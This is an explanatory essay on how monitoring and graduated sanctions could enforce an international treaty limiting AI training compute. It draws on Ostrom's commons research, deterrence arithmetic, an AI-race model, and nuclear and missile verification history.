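# Monitoring and graduated sanctions as a way to enforce international limits on AI development

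## What an enforcement system for AI limits consists of

Under an international limit on AI development, states would agree not to build AI systems beyond a stated size or capability, and to stop companies on their territory from doing so. Several draft agreements aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. A state that complies wants to know that its rivals do too, since a rival that secretly continued would gain an advantage over the states that stopped. One way to provide that assurance is to combine monitoring with graduated sanctions. Monitoring is the routine collection of information about what the parties do. Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and rise with the gravity or repetition of a violation.

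No binding international limit on AI development existed in late 2026. It is therefore an open question whether states could set up a system to enforce one, and whether that system would hold once a powerful member broke the rules.

### Why computation is the usual object of control

Making an AI model and using it are separate activities. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The trained weights are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a question or write a program.

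Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that the computers perform. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an agreement bans an activity or requires that it be monitored. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose two thresholds. Their draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and places no restrictions on smaller runs. They cite estimates of about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which is about four times the limit, and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

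Chips differ in speed, so counting them requires a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with a facility that draws about 10 megawatts of electricity. If each chip sustains 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a round figure of the right order of magnitude for an H100, a thousand chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 23 days, and ten thousand would reach it in a little over two.

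AI improves through more computation and better algorithms, and computation is much easier to inspect. A researcher can memorise an algorithm, and a model's weights fit on a disk. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which is why Scher and colleagues consider a limit on it verifiable. The chips also come from very few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. If the countries that host these firms joined an agreement, its inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory.

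The drafters want to limit capability, and computation is only a proxy for it. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale of training a model becomes dangerous, and that better algorithms and data will make a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP yield a more capable model over time. Their draft therefore also restricts some research, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance, which is much weaker evidence than a count of chips. A fixed threshold would permit increasingly capable models, but lowering it would bring ever smaller clusters of chips under the limits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become intractable as the computation needed for a violation shrinks. Even a complete count of chips would not show how they are being used, because the same chips can serve for training or inference.

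### The chain, and one imaginary violation

Koopmanschap and Barten find three components in international AI agreements: the rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and inspections. These components form a sequence of five parts, in the order they would apply to a violation: a checkable rule, monitoring, a finding of non-compliance, a graded response, and a way to return to good standing.

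Suppose a treaty caps training compute at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a company in a member state trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over five weeks, using 2,000 undeclared H100-equivalents in a converted warehouse. Because the limit is a number, anyone who can reconstruct the run can establish the breach by calculating how much compute it used. If the treaty instead banned "dangerous AI", the company could argue for years that its model was harmless.

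Someone first has to notice the warehouse, which draws around 2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites find facilities reliably only above about 10 megawatts, so the first hint is more likely to come from sales records showing that 2,000 chips never arrived at any declared site, or from a tip from an employee. Inspectors then ask for access. The company says it was only running an existing model, so the inspectors need logs or power measurements that distinguish training from inference. Using monitoring data to judge whether a party is keeping the rules is called verification.

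A finding of non-compliance is a formal decision, by a body that the treaty authorises, that a party has broken the rules. It is needed because the inspectors' opinion does not bind anyone. The accused government may deny that the training run took place, blame the company, or attack the evidence, and its allies may help it delay the decision. Without an agreed finding, every other member decides for itself whether there was a violation, and those with most to lose from a quarrel have an excuse to do nothing.

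If the finding comes and the government apparently knew nothing, the other members might publish the case, seal the chips and inspect the country's other data centres more often. If the government obstructed the inspectors, or a second warehouse turned up a year later, they might stop deliveries of new chips and then restrict trade more widely. The response is graded in that the members still have stronger measures available after the first step.

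To return to good standing, the state registers the chips, has the company delete the weights and accepts closer inspection for a fixed period, after which the penalties end. A state that expects to remain under penalties whatever it does has little reason to stop. Deletion is the weak point because inspectors can count chips but cannot prove that no copy of the weights survives. Even if the response prevents another training run, the model from this one may still exist.

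### Ostrom's villages

The pairing of monitoring with graduated sanctions comes from research on shared natural resources. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is about common-pool resources, such as grazing land, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, which many people use and where whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. The biologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that users will ruin such a resource unless someone from outside imposes a solution. Ostrom, an American political scientist who later shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, studied users who had avoided ruin by governing themselves. Her long-lasting cases came from Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines, and the youngest institutions among them were over 100 years old and the oldest over 1,000.

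Their rules had little in common. In a later chapter for *Property Rights and Land Policies*, which Ingram and Hong edited (2009), Ostrom recalls that she spent weeks searching the successful cases for shared rules, found none, and then moved up to a more general level. The result was a list of eight "design principles":

1. The boundaries of the resource, and of the group that may use it, are clear.
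2. Rules on what users may take fit local conditions and match what users must contribute.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and the users' behaviour, and are either users themselves or accountable to the users.
5. Users who break rules are likely to face graduated sanctions, depending on the seriousness and context of the offence.
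6. Users and officials have quick, cheap, local ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to organise.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, these activities take place in several nested layers.

Three Japanese mountain villages illustrate the fourth and fifth principles. Ostrom takes the case from fieldwork by the political scientist Margaret McKean. The villagers held forest and meadow in common and took timber, thatch, fodder and firewood from them. A headman usually announced the day on which the harvest of each product could begin. The mountain was closed outside the set periods, so a patrol could tell that anyone found there was breaking the rules without measuring what they had cut. Most of the villages hired "detectives", who rode over the commons every day in pairs.

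The detective could settle an occasional offence quietly by demanding cash and sake for himself. Offenders also lost their illegal harvest, equipment and horses, and had to pay the village a fine to get the equipment and horses back. The fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on the gravity of the offence and the offender's willingness to make amends. The most severe sanctions were ostracism and, as a last resort, banishment. One former detective remembered finding thirty intruders at once, including heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetable trellises because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village fined them, but had them pay it as a donation to the school.

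Medieval records from Castellón, an irrigated district in eastern Spain, allow a rough estimate of how often farmers stole water. The surviving books list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimates that some 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 in all, against roughly 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8 per cent. If the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would still be only about 3 per cent. Theft was this rare even though the usual fine was a few pennies at most, much less than the rules allowed.

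This puzzled Ostrom, who had spent fifteen years studying police forces and knew the standard economic view of crime, in which the expected penalty has to outweigh the gain. Here the first penalty was often far smaller than the gain. She argues that most users will keep the rules as long as most others do, and that nobody wants to be the only honest person in a group of cheats. An offender who receives a small fine learns that others are watching and would catch the next offender too, and everyone else is reassured that breaches are noticed. A heavy fine on a usually honest farmer in a desperate season might only produce resentment. Penalties rise for repeat offenders, who are the real threat to this arrangement. Ostrom adds that people who make honest mistakes may come to see the rules as unfair if they have no acceptable way to make up for them.

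Ostrom presented the list as speculative and declined to call the principles necessary conditions. In a later review of 33 papers, which she reports in the 2009 chapter, 24 supported the principles moderately or strongly and one strongly opposed them. Those papers concerned forests, pastures, irrigation and fisheries, so they provide little evidence about treaties.

### How states differ from villagers

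*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that the logic of shared resources is fundamentally similar at local and global scales, so the principles behind successful cooperation should be similar too. The parallel for AI limits would be a developer who gains privately from a larger training run while everyone shares the risk. (*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the principles differently, as a guide for communities that govern shared AI resources.) Stern (2011) is more cautious in *Design principles for global commons*, which examines both global resources and the risks of emerging technologies. He judges graduated sanctions probably as important globally as locally, but harder to apply because the parties live under different legal and political systems.

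No government stands above states, but the villagers in Ostrom's cases also handled day-to-day enforcement without an outside authority. As a last resort, a village could banish a man and keep its forest. Treaty members have no equivalent, because a state they expel keeps its territory, chips and engineers.

Stern counts the users of a local commons in tens to thousands and those of a global one in millions or billions. The global figure fits the climate better than frontier AI, since Scher and colleagues locate most frontier development in the United States and China. Such a small group of parties is easier to watch than a thousand irrigators but harder to punish. Castellón could fine any one farmer without much harm to the rest, while a penalty on one of two leading powers also hurts those who impose it and may end the agreement.

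Graduated punishment is also harder when inspectors know little about the offender. Ostrom expects it to work well where those who punish know a great deal about the offender's circumstances, as the detective did when he met thirty neighbours cutting poles. Foreign inspectors in the imaginary warehouse could not easily tell a rogue company from a secret state programme, and the right first penalty depends on which it was.

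The biggest difference is in the stakes. Stealing a turn of water might save one farmer's crop for the season, while an illegal training run might give a state a lasting military or economic lead and, if the drafters' fears are right, could do harm that no later penalty repairs. Ostrom describes one village, Shiwa, that was in a comparable position during a severe drought. A single breach of the dikes could have done so much damage that the village needed complete compliance, and the guards were as tempted as everyone else. All the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over.

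## When monitoring and penalties deter a state from cheating

A simple model shows how the monitoring and punishment a treaty needs depend on the stakes. Let G be a state's gain from a successful violation, p the probability that inspectors detect a violation, and S the violator's loss from the penalty. The model assumes that complying is worth zero, that every detected violation is penalized, and that the government cares only about the average result.

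### The inspection model

Suppose that inspectors who notice an illegal training run always do so early enough to stop it. The state keeps G only if nobody notices, which has probability 1 − p, and otherwise it pays S. On average, cheating yields (1 − p)G − pS. That is a loss when

p > G / (G + S).

With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 50, inspectors need a detection probability above 100/150, or 0.67. If the gain rises to 1,000 and the penalty stays the same, they need more than 0.95.

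Suppose inspectors find the run only after it has finished, and the state keeps the model. The state gains G whether or not it is caught, so cheating yields G − pS, and the penalty deters cheating only if pS exceeds G. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 50, the state gains 50 on balance even if it is certain to be caught.

| Gain G | Penalty S | Detection needed if inspectors can still stop the run | Detection needed if the run is over |
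|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | above 0.67 | even certainty is too little |
| 1,000 | 50 | above 0.95 | even certainty is too little |
| 1,000 | 500 | above 0.67 | even certainty is too little |
| 100 | 150 | above 0.40 | above 0.67 |

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, state the same requirement, that a violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it could gain by cheating. The punishment need not match the harm to other states, and a response that mirrors the offence may be fair but too weak to deter it.

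Early detection can deter cheating even without a penalty. Downs and colleagues quote the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, who argue that a high chance of discovery deters cheating by lowering its expected benefit, whether or not sanctions follow. In the model, this is true if the attempt itself costs something. If a secret data centre costs 10 and success is worth 100, a detection probability above 0.9 makes the project an expected loss even without a penalty. The argument fails if discovery comes after the training run is over, because the state then keeps the benefit.

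In 1977 the US Congress required "adequate verification" of arms agreements. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), Carter administration officials took this to mean that the United States should be able to identify significant evasions in time to respond effectively.

In the previous section's imaginary warehouse, 2,000 undeclared chips ran for five weeks. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding the warehouse in any given week, and the weeks are independent, the probability that they find it before the run ends is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 0.67, which just meets the standard in the first row of the table. To reach 0.95, they would need a weekly chance of about 46 per cent. A company with 10,000 chips could finish the same run in a week, which would give inspectors only one chance to find it, although a site of that size would also be easier to see from space.

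### If leaders think that a lead in AI is decisive

Nobody can measure the gain G from an illegal training run, so deterrence depends on how large the government believes it to be. If leaders expect the first state with superintelligence to keep its lead for good, G is enormous, and only near-certain detection would deter them. No realistic penalty is large enough if the violation succeeds before anyone notices. The penalty S may also shrink as G grows, because a state with a decisive lead could ignore or break the sanctions.

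A state that suspects its rival of cheating is harder still to deter. Complying is then worth less than zero, since it may mean losing the race. Monitoring therefore has to reassure honest states that their rivals are complying, as well as deter potential violators.

The problem is less hopeless than it could be, for two reasons. First, one illegal training run slightly above a threshold is unlikely to produce a decisive lead. If such a lead takes five runs, and inspectors have an even chance of stopping the programme at each, the state would complete all five only about 3 per cent of the time. Second, leaders who believe that superintelligence would escape human control may expect to gain little, or even to lose, by building it first. They would mainly need reassurance that their rivals were complying.

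### Why penalties might start small

Graduated sanctions start with a small penalty, which limits the damage from a false alarm while inspectors gather better evidence. The basic model omits false alarms, so in it a larger penalty is always better. Suppose instead that inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability f. A state that complies then loses fS on average, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises to (G + fS)/(G + S). With a gain (G) of 100, a penalty (S) of 50 and a false-alarm rate (f) of 10 per cent, it rises only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.70. But if the treaty set the penalty at 1,000, an honest member would expect to lose 100, as much as a successful cheat would gain, and might reasonably refuse to join.

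Heavier penalties also cannot deter honest mistakes, because nobody decides to make them. A company may miscount the computation in a training run, for example, or a ministry may misread a reporting rule.

The basic model also assumes that the other members always punish cheating. But trade sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, so governments look for reasons to avoid them. A penalty of 50 that is sure to be imposed deters more than a penalty of 500 that members would impose one time in twenty, because the second averages only 25. If the first offence brought a total trade ban, a state caught with one illegal warehouse would face no further penalty for opening a second.

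One drawback of graduated sanctions is that a state risks little by testing the limits of an agreement. Chayes and Chayes describe a case under the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on defences against ballistic missiles. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, arguably still on the edge, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought that this silence contributed to the Soviet decision to build another radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. After years of argument, the Soviet government admitted that Krasnoyarsk was a breach and agreed to eliminate it. The United States also tested the limits by putting opaque shelters over missile silos during modification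 work, despite a promise not to impede satellite observation.

Escalating penalties gradually also takes time, which matters more for AI than it did for radars. If a treaty's penalties began with a warning and rose once a month, the five-week run would be almost over by the second step. Slow escalation is poorly suited to a single training run, since one run may deliver most of the benefit of cheating. It is better suited to violations whose gains build up over many offences, as when a farmer repeatedly steals turns of water.

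A treaty could separate the measures that stop a violation from those that punish it. Inspectors could seal suspected chips at once, even on incomplete evidence, and release them if the suspicion proved wrong. The penalty could then start low for a plausible mistake and much higher for a large training run that a government had deliberately hidden.

### Experiments on punishment

Most of the evidence for graduated sanctions comes from communities that manage local natural resources. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies of Ostrom's eight principles, which include graduated sanctions, and found the principles well supported. But communities that grade their penalties differ from others in many ways, so it is hard to tell from field studies how much effect the grading itself has.

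Experimenters can vary the penalties and hold everything else constant. Usually, several people share a resource or a fund, and each earns more by taking too much or contributing too little, but all do worse if everyone does so. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner defended self-governance in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). They disputed the common assumption in political theory that people cannot credibly promise to resist a strong temptation unless an outsider enforces the promise.

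The closest test of graduated sanctions comes from *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024), a laboratory experiment in which participants shared a resource and sanctioned one another. It compared graduated sanctioning, based on the offender's history of breaches, with strict sanctioning, and rules that participants chose with rules imposed on them. Graduated sanctioning worked better than strict sanctioning in the long term. The experiment found only partial support for an advantage of self-chosen rules.

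Punishment does not always increase cooperation. Earlier research found that letting people punish one another does so when the costs and benefits of contributing are linear, meaning that each extra unit counts the same. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment with more realistic, nonlinear costs and benefits. Punishment increased neither cooperation nor the yield of the resource, whether or not the participants could also talk and make informal agreements. The agreements worked significantly better, although they were not binding.

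Who decides on the punishment also matters. Nynke van Miltenburg and colleagues let one individual, a majority or the whole group decide whether to punish a participant in a public goods game. Contributions were highest when one person could decide, lower under majority rule and lowest when unanimity was required. Collective decisions prevent abuses, such as punishing the people who contribute most, but groups find it hard to agree. A treaty that required every member's consent to a penalty would face the same difficulty, and the accused state might have a vote.

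These results support graduated sanctions as a way to sustain a working arrangement among people who meet repeatedly, but no participant in the experiments could win everything with one undetected move.

### Management or enforcement

Scholars of international law and politics disagree about how much treaties depend on punishment. Chayes and Chayes hold that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They argue that governments bargain at length, internally and with each other, before agreeing on a treaty, so its text reflects their interests to some extent. Once it is in force, officials follow it as routine because they do not have time to reconsider whether each rule is worth following. They also feel obliged to obey it. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can verify a general tendency to comply, but they adopt it as a useful working assumption. They also cite a survey of two hundred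 years of American foreign relations in which the political scientist Robert Keohane identified only forty interesting cases where an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of compliance.

On this view, most apparent violations occur because the treaty's text is ambiguous, a government lacks the means to comply, or a large economic change takes years. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully met the requirement to report their consumption. Most of those that had not reported were developing countries that needed technical help, so fining them would have achieved little. Adherents of this "managerial" view therefore favour clearer rules, assistance, more openness and better ways to settle disputes. They also accept some deviation if the treaty still serves its purpose, much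 as the police tolerate drivers slightly above the speed limit.

Downs and colleagues think this record reflects the kind of treaties states sign. Governments avoid agreements they expect members to break, so high compliance may show only that most treaties require little. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

Treaties that require deeper cuts are harder to enforce. In one example, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent without an agreement. If one cheats on a treaty to cut tariffs, the other suspends cooperation for a time. Two periods of suspension are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts require a longer suspension because they increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the value of the treaty. Even an endless suspension cannot sustain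 a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the limit exists because the worst available punishment is a return to the old tariffs.

Their historical cases show that some violations were deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships. A Japanese cruiser, the *Atago*, and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Ambiguous wording and a lack of engineers are unlikely to explain these excesses.

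Both schools also cite the rules against oil discharges from tankers. These largely failed until a treaty negotiated in 1978 required ships to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance with the new rule became almost perfect. The managerial school credits the ease of checking an equipment rule. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Because the same reform brought both changes, the case doesn't show whether either would have been enough on its own. It does suggest that drafters should regulate something visible and attach a penalty that operators care about, which is also the reasoning behind limits on chips.

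Some cases are also hard for the enforcement school to explain. The agreements on intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without providing for punishment, and the strategic arms agreement reduced warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so the cuts may have been a smaller sacrifice than they looked. They also concede that changes in ideas, technology and relative prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

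An AI limit would be deep for the leading states, because some existing models probably exceed the threshold that Scher and colleagues propose, and companies would have to give up work they have invested heavily in. The enforcement school therefore gives the better prediction for the United States and China, which is that few would trust such a limit for long without the prospect of serious consequences.

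The managerial view fits most other members better. Many states have no frontier developers and would gain little from cheating, but might lack the staff to track chips or inspect data centres. Even capable governments struggle to control private firms. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose export controls were presumably among the strictest. A company could likewise break an AI limit without its government's knowledge. Members would also disagree in good faith about ambiguous rules, for instance over whether several small runs that build on one another count as one large run. In these cases, help and clarification should come before punishment.

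Neither school's usual remedy works if a violation might be decisive. Tolerating some deviation makes sense for late reports but much less for secret frontier training. In the tariff example, a country that restores its tariffs harms the cheat and returns both countries to a situation they have survived before. But if states answered an illegal training run by resuming their own, they would bring back the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent, so their penalties would have to come from other areas, such as trade or access to chips.

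### Punishment and reward in a model of an AI race

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model this kind of race mathematically. Two teams develop AI over many rounds. A safe team pays for precautions and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe team skips them and advances at a higher speed, s. Each round brings a small profit, and the winner takes a large prize, which the teams share if they finish together. An unsafe winner has probability r of suffering a disaster and losing everything. The teams belong to a larger population, whose members tend to copy the more successful strategies.

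In the main examples a race takes 100 steps, the prize is 10,000 and each round is worth 4. The prize thus amounts to 100 per step, and speed matters far more than the profits along the way. Two safe teams split the prize, while a safe team that meets an unsafe one gets none of it. The outcome falls into three ranges:

- If r is above 1 − 1/(3s), the danger is great enough for safe development to spread without any sanctions.
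- If r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), everyone would do better if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads.
- If r is below 1 − 1/s, the extra speed is worth the risk, and unsafe development is better for the whole population.

If an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, incentives are useful only in the middle range, where the risk of disaster is between 0.33 and 0.78.

Han and colleagues then let safe teams punish unsafe rivals. A punishing team gives up some of its own speed to slow a rival that has made an unsafe move. Strong punishment works across the entire middle range, even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender and both come to a halt. In ordinary cooperation games, by contrast, punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the punisher far less than the offender. If the result carried over to states, members could deter violations with chip or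 trade restrictions that also hurt themselves, as long as the restrictions slowed the violator.

Two further results match the inspection model. Han and colleagues tried a rule under which unsafe teams risk being caught and losing that round's payoff. Their findings stayed the same, because a fine on current profits is too small compared with the prize. They also tried teams that begin safely and then copy the rival's last move. This did not improve safety, although such reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games, because copying a rival that has moved ahead does not take away its lead.

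A team can also reward a safe rival by giving up some of its own speed to make the rival faster. This helps against unsafe teams only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, the risk above which rewarding teams have the advantage over unsafe ones falls from 0.78 to 0.44. Safe teams that accept rewards without giving any do better than rewarding teams, so rewarding teams remain rare, although they help safe behaviour spread. In most of the middle range, punishment reduced unsafe development at least as well as rewards did.

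When the disaster risk is below 0.33 in this example, punishment harms welfare. Sanctions that burden the punisher little and the target heavily suppress fast development that would have left the population better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards did not have this effect, so Han and colleagues consider rewards safer while the risk is unknown, and punishment stronger once people know that the risk is high.

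The model differs greatly from a treaty. It assumes that teams always see whether their rival was unsafe in the previous round, but detecting violations is the hardest part of enforcement. The punishment also stays the same however often a team offends, so the model does not test graduated sanctions. Most importantly, a disaster in the model ruins only the team that took the risk, whereas the drafters of AI limits fear accidents that would also harm everyone who had complied. Adding such harm to the model would shrink the range in which unsafe racing benefits the population, and would weaken the case against punishment. Governments that disagree about the size of the risk would still disagree about sanctions. With the speeds in the example, a government that puts the risk at 10 per cent would consider sanctions over-regulation, while one that puts it at 50 per cent would consider them a necessary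 deterrent.

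## How arms control treaties monitor compliance

The deterrence models treat the probability of detection as a given. In practice, it depends on treaty inspectors, who have limited staff and work on terms that the inspected government has accepted. The most developed monitoring system is nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

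### Nuclear safeguards, step by step

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. Each government first declares its nuclear facilities, their designs, and the quantity, form and location of the material inside. It also has to keep national accounts of this material and report any changes.

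Material accounting resembles stocktaking in a shop. The operator records what enters and leaves, then measures what is left. The difference between the books and the measurement is the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Where a plant holds fuel in solid, numbered assemblies, inspectors can count them, and the count should match the plant's records exactly. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because they have to be measured, and every measurement has some error. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, up to 80 kg could appear to be missing even though nobody has taken any.

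The IAEA judges how much a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). These figures allow for losses during manufacture. The 80 kg of measurement error would therefore equal ten significant quantities, so accounting alone cannot show whether a significant quantity is missing from a large plutonium plant.

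Inspectors seldom measure everything, so they take samples. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives 90 per cent as a "high" detection probability and 20 per cent as a "low" one. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each, and a government empties eight of them. If inspectors open n containers at random, the chance that they miss all eight is about (1 − n/1,000)<sup>8</sup>. They would have to open about 250 containers to reach 90 per cent, but only 28 to reach 20 per cent. Only the larger sample would exceed the 67 per cent needed for deterrence in the previous section's first example. The agency also usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less, since its staff have to investigate each one.

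Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, although it does not prevent them from doing so. Seals and cameras preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. If nobody could have touched the material since it was last measured, inspectors do not need to measure it again. The IAEA treats a broken seal or signs of tampering with its equipment as a possible anomaly that it must resolve, not as proof of theft.

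Inspection frequency depends on breakout time, the time between deciding to violate a treaty and benefiting from the violation. The IAEA estimates how long a state with factories ready to operate would need to turn each type of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, and uses that estimate to set a target for how quickly a diversion should be detected.

| Material | Time to make metal parts | Detection target |
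|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Transport and final assembly, which the estimates exclude, would give inspectors some extra time. Even so, a monthly check could come too late if a state already holds the metal. The system gives much better warning for the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel, because a government would need months of further work to make it usable in a weapon.

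Finally, the agency compares its findings with the state's reports and publishes a yearly conclusion. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had spent over 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 facilities the previous year, and that the agency had reached conclusions for 179 states (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, 2026).

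### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991 the agency concentrated on declared material at declared sites. Iraq's accounts for those sites were largely correct, and inspectors who regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad found the declared fuel in place. Nobody was checking for what Iraq had left out of its declaration, and Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites elsewhere. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) points out that American intelligence had also failed to see how far the programme had advanced. It came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers.

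In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol also reports on its uranium mines, nuclear research and production of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often within 24 hours, and take swabs that pick up microscopic particles of uranium. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes since 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards, because they altered both what inspectors look for and what inspectors do.

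The additional protocol is voluntary. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements and 137 of them also had an additional protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For 61 others, it could conclude only that the declared material did. It could have reached about the same conclusion for Iraq in 1990.

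Even with wider powers, the IAEA has been slow to uncover undeclared nuclear work. In 2025 it concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. It could not determine whether the nuclear material involved was still outside safeguards.

### Counting missiles

Missiles are easier to count than plutonium because they are large and made in a few factories. The first American–Soviet limits, in 1972, covered launchers in fixed silos, which satellites could photograph. Each side monitored the other through its own national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide launchers from it. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made this agreement possible. Similar talks on a freeze had failed in 1964, when neither side could monitor the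 other well enough.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The launchers for these missiles could move at night and escape the satellites, so the two governments exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and site, and let inspectors check the lists and watch the destruction of almost 2,700 missiles. The total ban made violations easier to identify because, once the destruction was complete, a single missile was proof of one, just as anyone on the mountain out of season was an offender in Ostrom's Japanese villages.

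One Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, continued to make a permitted intercontinental missile that closely resembled a banned one. American inspectors lived beside the plant for years and watched its gate around the clock. They had a scanner that could show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Utah. At bases for the permitted missile, Soviet crews had to open the shelter roofs within hours of an American request, so that the inside was visible to satellites.

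The START treaties of 1991 and 2010 limited long-range weapons without banning them, so inspectors had to count them. The later treaty, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. The parties exchanged data twice a year and could make up to 18 inspections annually. An inspector could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their shape. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* notes that agreements between the superpowers were generally narrow in scope but strong in verification.

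A government's disclosure and national intelligence, rather than inspections, revealed the best-known breaches of the INF Treaty. In 1990 East Germany's government disclosed that it held Soviet missiles of a banned type, which the Soviet Union had left out of its declared data. The right to inspect ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States used evidence from its intelligence services to publicly accuse Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

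### Chemical and biological weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the members destroy them, and the United States was the last to finish, in 2023. The destruction was slow and expensive but fairly easy to verify, because the declared weapons were stored in known depots.

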